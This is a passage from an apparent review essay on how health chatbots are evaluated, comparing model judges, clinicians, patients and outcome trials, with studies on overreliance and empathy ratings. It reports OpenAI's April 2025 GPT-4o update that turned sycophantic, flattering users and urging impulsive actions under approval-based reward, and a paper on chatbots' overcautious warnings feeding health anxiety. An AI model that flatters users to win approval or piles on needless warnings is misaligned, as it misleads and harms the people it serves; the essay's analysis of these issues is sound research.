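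### Agreeing on a verdict for different reasons

A developer who acts on a judge's reasons may change the wrong thing, even when the judge and a clinician reach the same verdict. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether judges detect when an answer to a patient omits something important. The study used 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and 1,281 answers from HealthBench. For the first set, clinicians had listed the omissions and how much harm each could do. The study had no direct verdicts from clinicians for the HealthBench answers, so GPT-4.1 marked them against criteria that clinicians had written. The results for that set therefore compare judges with clinicians only indirectly.

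Three models served as judges, with instructions that ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. The counts in the paper imply that judge and reference agreed on about 55% of verdicts. Calling every answer incomplete would have produced 64% agreement, because most were incomplete. A better measure is the probability that a judge scores a complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is chance. The best judge reached 0.66 on HealthBench and 0.56 on the other set. These figures exclude a checklist test on HealthBench in which the judges used the same criteria as the reference. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judge would have saved them very little work.

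The reasons matched even less often. When both sides called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For an answer about weightlifting during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge listed as missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. An automated system that rewrote the answer to add what the judge listed would have made it longer and still left out the clinician's warning. A model also classified the reasons, guided by 20 hand-labelled examples, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

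When a judge rejected an answer that the reference had passed, it usually required something the clinicians thought unnecessary (50% to 81% of such cases, depending on the instructions). This finding comes closest to the invented bonus for extra paragraphs, because a chatbot tuned to these judges would probably add material that clinicians consider inessential. The caregivers had already complained that answers were too long. However, the connection between the two studies is an inference, since DeLucia and colleagues did not ask patients and Huang and colleagues did not test judges.

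Their results also illustrate another suspected bias, which is that scores bunch near the top of the scale. Using the three-point scale without examples, Llama 3.3 flagged only 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers and none of the incomplete answers in the other set. If nearly every answer passes, developers can't use the score to tell which version is better, and they may miss an improvement that matters to patients.

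But model judges don't always bunch their scores at the top. GPT-5 Mini, using a five-point scale based on potential harm, flagged 93% of the incomplete answers in the pregnancy and mental health set, and so many complete ones that only 35% of its flags were right. The caregivers bunched their scores too, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 on every criterion. Bunching makes scores less informative, but it doesn't reliably distinguish models from users.

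### Patient-ready and easy to understand

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) has the advantage of real users. It covers ten chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases, each drawing on the clinical guideline for one disease. The chatbots were available in Germany for five months, and users asked them 6,291 questions. A model judge, given examples of rheumatologists' ratings, scored every answer on a three-point scale for several qualities. It gave 21.9% of the answers the top rating for patient-readiness. In a survey of 602 users, 84.1% agreed that the answers were easy to understand.

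These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the judge badly misjudged users' views. The 21.9% is the share of answers that received the highest of the judge's three ratings, whereas the 84.1% is the share of survey respondents who chose "agree" or "strongly agree" when giving their general impression of the chatbot. Readiness for patients is also a broader quality than being easy to understand, so someone could find every answer clear while the judge gave each a 2 for readiness, without either being mistaken. The survey was also optional, so people who had given up on the chatbot were less likely to fill it in.

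The comparison with clinicians is fairer because the clinicians used the same scale as the judge. Two rheumatologists independently rated 100 randomly chosen answers, and one found 93 fully patient-ready while the other found 86. The judge was much harsher. Wilhelmi and colleagues suggest that models tend to avoid the ends of a scale, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge gave 95.3% of the answers the top rating for safety. It seems to have applied a stricter standard for what is ready for patients. A developer who tuned the chatbot to that rating might spend months rewriting answers that the rheumatologists and most surveyed users already found acceptable.

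The survey also found that only 67.3% of respondents considered the answers trustworthy, well below the share who found them easy to understand. None of the judge's ratings could have shown this. Some respondents asked for more detail about the sources. One found the answers very dry and thought ChatGPT's voice mode less professional but more empathetic. The judge rated 70.4% of the answers highly patient-centred, but it is unknown whether patients would have chosen the same ones. Wilhelmi and colleagues recommend that patients rate individual answers in future so that researchers can check the judge's ratings against theirs.

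### When readers like what the models like

The evidence suggests that readers prefer model-written prose. This weakens the case for letting the public set the standard, which would be stronger if judges favoured such prose and the public did not. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 US adults pairs of articles correcting false claims about COVID-19, one written by professional fact-checkers and the other by a language model. The researchers chose human articles of 250 to 350 words so that length would not reveal which articles were model-written, and they did not tell readers that AI was involved.

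In 495 comparisons, readers preferred the model's article about 62% of the time, whether they were judging clarity, persuasiveness or whether it had the necessary information. For persuasiveness, 29% preferred the human article and the rest had no preference. Readers liked the models' direct structure and calm tone, and described some of the human articles as angry, accusatory or cluttered. No model judge took part, but one that favored model-written prose would have agreed with the majority here.

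Automated measures of the text would have led to the opposite conclusion, because they scored the models' articles as harder to read, less certain and weaker in their use of evidence. This supports asking readers instead of calculating a readability score, but it isn't evidence that model judges in particular differ from readers.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had a GPT-4 judge, ten dietitians, ten psychologists and twenty laypeople choose between pairs of answers to questions about diet and mental health. The judge agreed with laypeople considerably more often than with the professionals. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with professionals by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with laypeople by the same amount.

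The professionals' explanations suggest that they and the judge differed over how much detail an answer should include. The professionals valued short, simple answers, and one psychologist worried that too much information could alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The judge tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the judge agreed more with laypeople because developers train models mostly on lay raters' preferences. If so, training brings judges' ratings closer to the public's and further from clinicians'.

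This seriously weakens the premise that judges differ from the people served. In that study, a standard set by laypeople would have led to much the same choices as one set by the judge, and the dietitians and psychologists would have objected to both. Most of the evidence for a systematic difference compares judges with clinicians, so it can't be applied to patients.

People who hold this position can answer that these laypeople were not the people served. They were paid participants who compared answers to someone else's question and had no personal stake in it. The study is also small and its models are old. With 25 questions in each field, the difference between 80% agreement with laypeople and 64% with dietitians is four questions. But these objections only make it uncertain again whether judges differ from patients. To show a systematic difference, researchers would need ratings of the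 same answers from judges and from the patients who had asked the questions.

### Disagreement among users, and facts they cannot check

Even if researchers did find such a difference, opponents could still object that users cannot check medical facts and that they disagree among themselves, so there may be no single standard for them to set.

The caregivers disagreed most about empathy. On an index where 1 means consensus and 0 an even spread of opinion, their agreement averaged 0.38 for empathy and 0.64 for accuracy. Of the 415 negative comments, 77 were about cold answers and 37 about overly empathetic ones. Eighteen caregivers rejected any display of empathy by an AI, and some said it made them doubt the medical information. Caregivers welcomed disclaimers advising them to consult a doctor when the question concerned a dose, but often found them patronising when the question was simple.

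Averaging users' ratings does not resolve their disagreement about tone. Suppose that six parents out of ten give a warm answer 5 points and the other four give it 1, while all ten give a plain answer 3. The warm answer averages 3.4 and the plain one 3, so a chatbot tuned to the average would use the warm answer with everyone, including the four parents who gave it 1. A chatbot could instead ask people which tone they prefer, as Huang and colleagues propose. Such disagreement is at least as much of a problem for a model judge that gives a single score, because the score has to favor one tone without information about who is reading.

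Developers also have to decide whose preferences to collect. Most of the caregivers were white, all lived in the United States, and all had looked for medical information online. People elsewhere may want something different, so researchers in India have brought community members into their evaluation.

The objection about medical facts is stronger, because patients usually can't see what an answer has left out. Zhou and colleagues found that references to reputable sources made the models' articles seem professional, even though models sometimes get citations wrong or invent them. The caregivers agreed most closely in their ratings of accuracy, the quality they were least able to verify, so agreement among users doesn't prove they are right. People may also rely too much on advice they like and act on it when it is wrong.

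Users sometimes catch mistakes. The rheumatology chatbot relied on an outdated guideline and told someone that no JAK inhibitor was specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis. A user pointed out in a comment that two drugs in that class, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, are approved for the disease. People who have lived with an illness for years can know a good deal about its treatment, but developers should not count on one of them reading every answer.

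The usual reply is that users need only judge what they are competent to judge. Clinicians would first reject any answer that was false or unsafe, and users would then choose among the rest. In the invented vaccine case, a physician would reject any answer telling the parent that she could postpone the dose, whatever the parent thought of it. Parents would decide whether an accurate answer should begin with her sleepless nights or go straight to the evidence. Huang and colleagues similarly left out of their survey criteria that require medical expertise, such as agreement with clinical guidelines and potential for harm.

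This answers the objection for most questions of tone, but responsibility for length is harder to divide. A clinician may insist on five warnings when a tired parent will take in two. The clinician can better judge which warnings matter, and the parent can better judge how much she can absorb, so neither can settle the length alone. Several caregivers suggested a short first answer, with more on request. That would help with background and explanations, but the first answer has to include any warning sign that should send a child to hospital, because the parent may never ask for more.

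## The case for health outcomes over anyone's preferences

Even if clinicians screen answers for safety and parents choose among the rest, both groups judge an answer by reading it. Supporters of an outcome standard think answers should instead be judged by what happens afterward. On this view, an answer to a parent's question about the measles vaccine serves her well if she decides correctly and her daughter stays healthy. Her approval of the answer, like that of a physician or a model judge, matters only to the extent that it affects what she does next.

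The argument for prioritizing health outcomes depends on how often people like and trust advice that would harm them. If people nearly always approved of good advice and rejected bad advice, developers could keep using approval as a convenient substitute for outcomes, and the dispute would matter little in practice.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared lay readers' trust in doctors' answers with their trust in a model's. GPT-3 answered 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and their ratings put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers from a pool of 90, made up of 30 by doctors and 30 from each AI group. They imagined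 being the patient and did not know who had written each answer.

| Lay readers' average rating | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |

The low-accuracy AI answers did about as well as the doctors' answers on every measure. Readers trusted the accurate AI answers 0.20 points more than the inaccurate ones, and the inaccurate ones 0.21 points more than the doctors' answers. Both gaps are small and may be partly noise. If they are real, a developer who tuned a chatbot to these ratings would raise its trust score about as much by making it write like GPT-3 instead of a HealthTap doctor as by making its medical answers accurate.

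The doctors' poor writing may partly explain the result. Some of their answers were cramped and full of typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand than the model's. The study's points system also gave the low-accuracy label to answers that two physicians accepted, one doubted and one rejected, so the result does not show that readers would believe advice that every doctor considers dangerous. GPT-3 is also long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they write at least as fluently, and a reader who couldn't spot GPT-3's errors is unlikely to do better with theirs.

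### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI collects approval on a much larger scale, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, a widely used ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

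OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did the results of an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

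This is good evidence that real users' approval can mislead a developer, which is a problem for anyone who wants users' ratings to set the standard. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment. OpenAI also did not measure anyone's health. The uneasy testers noticed the problem first, followed by OpenAI's staff, who were watching user feedback among other signals, and both groups did so by forming opinions. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". A defender of user ratings could reasonably answer that OpenAI should have asked people again a month later.

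Developers who want to follow users' preferences also have to decide which ones to follow. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people say they value with what they reward. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and safety, then scored 29,347 responses from 21 language models. These were general conversations, not health consultations. Participants gave factuality an average importance of 89 out of 100. But among responses to the same message, features the survey had not mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were linked to scores at least as strongly as text measures meant to capture the surveyed qualities.

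Still, participants who gave a quality high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it. They seem to have rewarded answers that appeared factual, which is reasonable when nobody can check everything, but it leaves a health developer with the problem that Shekar and colleagues found. Specific requests were more informative than general priorities, as people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores.

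### One piece of advice in four voices

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) provides the best evidence that, in health, what people prefer can differ from what leads to good decisions. The study involved 61 Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan. ASHAs are community health workers, typically women with a high-school education who serve their home communities. Nearly a million of them support maternal and newborn care across rural India.

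The researchers made static pictures of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave identical health information in different voices. The first neutrally stated when the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, is due. The second said that 84% of ASHAs in the area follow this schedule, and the third attributed it to Radhika, a fellow ASHA. The fourth cited Health Department guidelines, under the department's emblem. In a pilot, five other ASHAs all recognised who was meant to be speaking.

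Each worker saw the chatbots in two pairs and chose one from each pair. Workers chose the peer-story version in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the official version in 11. They said the peer version felt like talking to another ASHA, and one said she could ask it about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. Another found the official version too formal and felt it was checking her instead of helping her.

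The researchers then tested whether the workers would act on the advice. Each read four exchanges, two on routine questions and two in which the official protocol clashed with what families would accept. Across the study, about half the answers were wrong. In one wrong answer, written in the voice of a peer, a worker read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of this rule and was confused. But according to the answer, another ASHA from her own health centre had advised the same, so she agreed, thinking it might be an update she had not been trained on.

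Her case helps to separate three things that developers easily confuse. Her preference is which chatbot she would rather use. Her trust is her willingness to act on what she reads, and she could have preferred the friendly chatbot and still rejected this advice. Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the advice is, so one answer cannot reveal it. Suppose she reads ten answers from each chatbot, eight correct and two wrong. She follows all ten from the friendly one, and from the official one she follows seven of the correct answers and neither of the wrong ones. Wadhwa and colleagues measure calibrated trust as

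$$\text{calibrated trust} = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{incorrect})$$

which gives 100% − 100% = 0 for the friendly chatbot and 87.5% − 0% = 87.5 points for the official one. The friendly chatbot wins on preference, and on trust by 100% to 70%. If one of the wrong answers is the one about the missed vaccine, it also leaves a child unprotected against measles.

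The real results looked much like this. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the paper's percentages and combine routine and difficult questions.

| Voice | Preference wins | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Story about a peer | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
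| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

Researchers call following incorrect advice overreliance. The official voice, which was the least popular, nearly eliminated overreliance, and workers still followed its correct advice about 90% of the time. Calibrated trust was about 82 points for the official voice and −9 for the peer story. The official voice's advantage over the neutral one was statistically significant. The peer story significantly increased overreliance, but its lower calibrated trust could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

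Several workers said that the formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. Another possible explanation is that an ASHA has been trained on the department's guidelines, so she can check a claim about them from memory, but she can't check what Radhika did, which might even be true. If that is why the official voice worked, it may not work for patients. A parent with no training might accept a false statement from the health department more readily than one from a stranger's neighbour.

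The numbers are also small, and workers saw single exchanges on paper-like mock-ups. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the official voice could lose its effect once people get used to it. It might also discourage people from asking. One worker had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. Correct advice can't help someone who won't open the chatbot, so preferences still matter when health outcomes are the standard, because they affect whether people use it. The researchers propose messages that combine a peer's story with the official guideline, but have not tested them.

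### Trust that depends on who is speaking

A model judge given only the text of an answer lacks much of the information that influenced these workers. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) isolated one such influence, the stated source of an answer, in an online survey of 142 people. Each participant read six answers to health questions, either all written by human professionals or all written by GPT-4. The researchers labelled three of the six as coming from human professionals and three as coming from AI, regardless of the true source, and participants rated their trust on a 13-item questionnaire.

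| Average trust (1–5) | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals wrote it | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 4.07 | 3.87 |

Participants trusted GPT-4's answers slightly more than the professionals' (3.97 against 3.89). The label made a bigger difference, as answers labelled as human scored 4.04 and those labelled as AI scored 3.82. Without a label, readers can't tell from the prose who wrote an answer. When Shekar and colleagues asked 98 people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, the participants were right about half the time, and roughly as confident when they were wrong.

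The consequence for a text-only judge is easy to state. Let $T(x, s, u)$ be the trust that reader $u$ places in text $x$ when she believes that $s$ wrote it, and let $J(x)$ be the judge's score. If a developer changes the label and leaves the text alone,

$$\Delta T = T(x, \text{human}, u) - T(x, \text{AI}, u), \qquad \Delta J = J(x) - J(x) = 0$$

In the survey, $\Delta T$ averaged 0.22 points. Better text analysis would not let the judge detect this, because the text is the same in both cases.

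A developer could add the label to the judge's prompt, but trust also depends on $u$. In Rajasthan, an ASHA with 20 years' experience wanted to hear from another ASHA who understood the local tensions over COVID vaccination. A newcomer who met other ASHAs once a month preferred the department's guidelines because she didn't know the colleagues in the stories. To account for this, the judge would need to know each reader's history and predict her reaction. It would then be a simulated user, and simulated users do not always predict what real people do.

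Labels affect expert opinion too. Shekar and colleagues had three physicians rate answers from doctors and AI, knowing which were which, and the physicians rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate and complete. When six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source, there was no significant difference. Since different people did the two ratings, the label may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who validates a judge against physicians should hide the source from them, or the judge may look wrong when it disagrees with ratings that are biased against AI.

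A label that led people to accept bad advice would matter more. Sun and colleagues could not test for this because they had removed GPT-4 answers with harmful content. Shekar and colleagues told another 100 readers that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. The doctor label raised trust in accurate AI answers but had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate ones. This is mildly reassuring, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect.

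### Trials that measured what people did

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do after using a chatbot. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports the largest trial with clear results, which involved 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China. The researchers randomly assigned 180 school classes to either two weeks with a chatbot built on a large language model or usual care. In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. That is roughly one more girl vaccinated or booked for every 19 parents given the chatbot. Parents in the chatbot group were also more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49.1%, compared with 17.6%).

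The chatbot changed behaviour, and the effect was large in relative terms, although about 93% of the parents who had it still had not booked an appointment. Bookings also don't show whether health improved, because the vaccine is mainly meant to prevent cancers that usually take decades to develop.

*Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a systematic review, includes a less favourable result from a trial of an AI chatbot that encouraged adolescent men who have sex with men to take PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Fewer of them scheduled a clinic visit or started the medicine than in groups that relied on peer-led outreach. The review also covers studies that linked chatbots to better toothbrushing among young children and a 60% drop in adolescents' weekly sugar intake. However, most of the evidence on behaviour was reported by users or caregivers,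 without long-term objective checks, and parents who have used a toothbrushing chatbot for weeks may give the answers they know are expected.

The comparison group probably explains much of the variation. The Chinese chatbot did better than usual care, whereas the Pennsylvania chatbot eventually did worse than written materials and the PrEP chatbot did worse than people. These trials differ in too many ways to establish a rule, but a chatbot that is better than usual care may still be worse than a leaflet or a peer.

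A trial may also test more than the chatbot. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports a trial among South Asians in which participants could also contact trained research assistants. Offering both may well be the right way to run a health service, but this design cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the assistants'.

### Delay, cost and value choices

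The practical objection to outcomes is that developers cannot wait for them. A team may compare dozens of versions of a prompt before a release, and a judge can score them all in an afternoon. The Chinese trial ran from January to May. It was also large enough only because the difference was large. Suppose the developers wanted to know whether a new version would raise the 7.1% to 8.1%. With the usual 5% significance threshold, an 80% chance of detecting that improvement would require about

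$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.071(0.929)+0.081(0.919)]}{0.01^2} \approx 11{,}000$$

parents in each group, more than eight times as many as the trial had. Assigning whole classes would push the number higher still.

Supporters of an outcome standard can use health workers' decisions as a substitute for health outcomes, since researchers can measure decisions much sooner. Wadhwa and colleagues needed 55 minutes with each worker and two weeks of fieldwork. Such tests belong between a judge's score and a full trial, and a developer could reasonably run one before each major release. However, they measure stated decisions, and an ASHA who says she would follow some advice may act differently during a home visit.

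Somebody also has to decide which decisions are correct. In one of the difficult cases, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility and her family resists. Following the official training guides, the researchers treated continued counselling as correct and giving up as incorrect. One ASHA said that sometimes she can't push, because the family is aggressive about its choice and doesn't want her involved. A worker who chooses to stop may be protecting her safety or her chance of being let in next time. There are good reasons for the protocol too, including the mother's own wishes, but the test counts stopping as overreliance whatever the worker's reasons. The correct decision is clearer for vaccination, but Chinese families mostly pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. A trial that counts only uptake records a failure when a parent understood the advice but needed the money for something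 else.

Even calibrated trust involves a choice about how bad each error is, because it subtracts the rate at which users follow wrong answers from the rate at which they follow correct ones, as if the two mattered equally. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 980 are correct. Users who follow all of them act on 20 wrong answers and have a calibrated trust of zero. Users who behave as the ASHAs did with the official voice would follow about 880 correct answers and two wrong ones. They would avoid 18 errors but ignore about 100 correct answers, which is better only if following a wrong answer is more than about five and a half times as bad as ignoring a correct one.

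Wadhwa and colleagues think overreliance is the worse error. An ASHA who rejects correct advice still has her training, supervisors and colleagues, but one who follows wrong advice may give the wrong dose. This is plausible for trained workers. A parent alone with a feverish baby at night has less to fall back on, so overreliance may not be the worse error for her.

The same weighing applies to caution, including advice to see a doctor. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that overly cautious answers harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one of their examples, a user's chest pain has been evaluated as benign more than 20 times. Another warning about heart attacks could feed the fear and lead to more visits and needless tests, each with its own risks. They also suspect that some of the caution protects companies from liability more than it protects users.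 Reassurance has risks too, since telling an anxious person not to worry may bring relief for an hour but slow her recovery. She might approve of the reassurance, and a strict model judge might approve of the warning, even though neither helps her.

The evidence is thin. The researchers put 21 questions to three chatbots, based on the experience of two team members who have or had obsessive-compulsive disorder, and one of the question writers labelled the responses. When a second person labelled ten of the responses, the average kappa for agreement between the two was 0.53, and it was 0 for whether a response reinforced "what if" thinking. The researchers did not follow any users to see whether cautious answers made them worse. But the mechanism is credible, because in a study they cite, people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low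 health anxiety felt relieved.

The harm from over-caution that Guo and colleagues describe is itself a bad outcome, so it doesn't refute the outcome standard, but it does make the standard harder to apply. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would have an advantage in a trial that recorded only missed emergencies. Researchers would also have to record needless visits and anxiety, then decide how many visits and how much anxiety to accept in order to catch one heart attack early.

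## Whether judges respond to emotion as people do

Measuring users' anxiety after every change to a chatbot would take too long, so developers would like a model judge to estimate it from the text. Whether a judge can do this depends on what they ask of it. In the invented vaccine case, Answer B began with the parent's sleepless nights. Developers could ask a judge to recognise whether these words acknowledge her fear, predict whether she will feel understood, or predict whether she will change her mind and keep the appointment.

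These are separate abilities, though studies of empathy often treat them as one. Recognising the words requires only the text. Predicting the parent's feelings also requires some knowledge of her, since some of the caregivers surveyed earlier wanted no empathy from an AI. Predicting her decision is even harder, because she can feel understood and still believe her sister.

### Recognising empathic wording

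The best result in health comes from eye care. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 400 questions posted under YouTube videos about eye conditions. Two other models scored each answer for empathy, and a third settled their disagreements. A senior ophthalmologist, who was one of the researchers, and a resident then rated 640 of the answers. On empathy, the model judge agreed with the ophthalmologist (Cohen's kappa 0.79) and the resident (0.74) more than the two doctors agreed with each other (0.65). On completeness, the doctors agreed with each other more (0.57) than with the judge (0.44 and 0.47).

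The scale explains much of the judge's success with empathy. An answer scored 1 if it was dismissive, hostile or blaming, 2 if it was neutral and respectful, and 3 if it explicitly acknowledged the person's emotions or offered support. Current chatbots are seldom hostile, so the judge is probably usually deciding whether the answer contains a sentence such as "I understand how worrying this must be". Agreement is higher on narrow questions like this one.

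A higher score on this scale isn't always better. Bulla and colleagues regard a 2 as fully appropriate when a factual question contains no emotional cue, and 58% of the questions were factual. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged between 2.60 and 2.79, depending on its instructions, and GPT 5.2 between 2.10 and 2.13. Claude therefore expressed sympathy more often, but no patient rated the answers, so we don't know from these scores whether the people who asked wanted it.

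*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider range of questions. Three communication experts from the research team, crowd workers (people paid small sums for online tasks), and language models rated 200 text conversations on 21 qualities. In each conversation, one person described a problem and another offered support. The median kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts was 0.60, about the same as the 0.58 among the experts. Between the crowd workers and the experts, the median was 0.33 according to the paper's table but 0.20 according to its discussion.

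The model did best when the text contained an obvious marker. Its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on whether the supporter had encouraged the other person to say more, which usually means asking a question, but only 0.17 on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better on dismissal, and the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.35 to 0.51. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts thought dismissive because it treats a person's particular trouble as one that everyone shares. The sentence contains no rude words, and one crowd worker took it as validating.

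This weakness matters because a patient who feels dismissed may not come back. It also affects later research. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) uses a model judge to measure how well people offer support on six qualities, including dismissing emotions, and states that models can annotate all six reliably. Newer judges may be better at this than those of 2025, but they would need to improve a lot on a kappa of 0.17.

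Judges can also recognise some things that ordinary readers overlook. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a therapist. The researchers looked at whether each reply soothed the writer, reframed the situation, or endorsed the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can be kind when someone has been treated unfairly, but it can harden a mistaken belief. If the parent in the invented case wrote that her doctor was hiding the truth about vaccines, a reply could comfort her without agreeing.

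Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies, and two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of them. The judges' kappa with the average of the two raters was between 0.63 and 0.72 on all three behaviours. When 94 US adults rated replies from the same set, their majority vote identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both counselling raters had marked.

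| Quality rated (all figures are kappa) | Judge with experts | Experts with each other | Lay raters with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, Bulla and colleagues | 0.74–0.79 | 0.65 | not measured |
| Median of 21 qualities, Kumar and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Dismissing emotions, Kumar and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.35–0.51 | 0.12 |
| Soothing, Chi and colleagues | 0.67–0.72 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
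| Endorsing, Chi and colleagues | 0.63–0.65 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The last row somewhat overstates how well the judges did. Chi and colleagues compared them with an average of two experts, which is steadier than either expert alone, and they warn against concluding that the judges outperformed people. They also picked the 60 replies to cover the full range of Qwen's endorsement scores, which makes high agreement easier to reach than on typical replies. Still, the table as a whole is good evidence that recent judges can identify many kinds of emotional wording about as well as trained people. The older open models in the study of 1,080 answers described earlier did much worse on empathy.

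### Predicting how a reader will feel

Raters had to make predictions to score some of the 21 qualities. In one set of conversations, people recorded a description of a difficult situation, received a written reply from a stranger, and rated how understood, validated or cared for it made them feel. The experts, the crowd workers and the model then estimated those feelings from the text. On the six qualities that recipients had rated, median agreement (kappa) with their ratings was 0.33 for the crowd workers and 0.11 for the experts.

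Kumar and colleagues do not report how well the model's estimates matched the recipients' ratings, the figure a health developer would most want. On these six qualities, the model's agreement was 0.45 to 0.63 with the experts and 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowd workers. Its ratings were therefore closer to those of the experts, who matched the recipients less well than the crowd workers did. The model could still have matched the recipients better than the experts did, since its agreement with one group doesn't determine its agreement with another.

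The experts' low figure may also be less damning than it looks. Recipients mostly used the top of the seven-point scale, perhaps out of politeness, and this version of kappa penalises a difference in level even when the order is the same. Suppose three recipients rate their replies 5, 6 and 7, and an expert rates the same replies 3, 4 and 5. The expert has ranked them perfectly. With squared differences as the penalty,

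$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed mean squared difference}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}} = 1 - \frac{4}{5.33} = 0.25$$

An expert who was simply stricter would get a low kappa even if they knew exactly who felt most understood. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers and recipients may have agreed with each other partly because both scored generously.

Predicting average reactions is easier than predicting one person's. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 participants read accounts of verbal harassment along with replies written by people or by language models. They rated the models' replies higher for taking the person's perspective, validating emotions and suggesting action, as an automated analysis of the wording had also found. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave three models' replies to 101 Reddit posts average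 empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a psychology background. A judge that favoured model-written sympathy would have been right about these averages, but it might have been wrong about many individual readers and about someone who repeatedly gets the same pattern of sympathy from a chatbot.

Even average ratings can hide a difference that a judge has correctly recognised. The lay raters in the study of venting and advice-seeking found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend's replies endorsed more and reframed less. A developer who used the judges' endorsement scores to predict what readers would like would have been wrong here, but could still have used them to find replies that agree too readily. However, the raters were reading about somebody else's distress, and Chi and colleagues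 did not measure whether endorsement made anyone feel worse later.

People's ratings of advice also depend on what they are asked. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes from a different team than the study of empathic communication. It used 50 posts from a Reddit community for people who struggle with self-discipline. For each post, the researchers collected two highly rated human comments and generated replies with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources and counselling, and did not know who had written each response.

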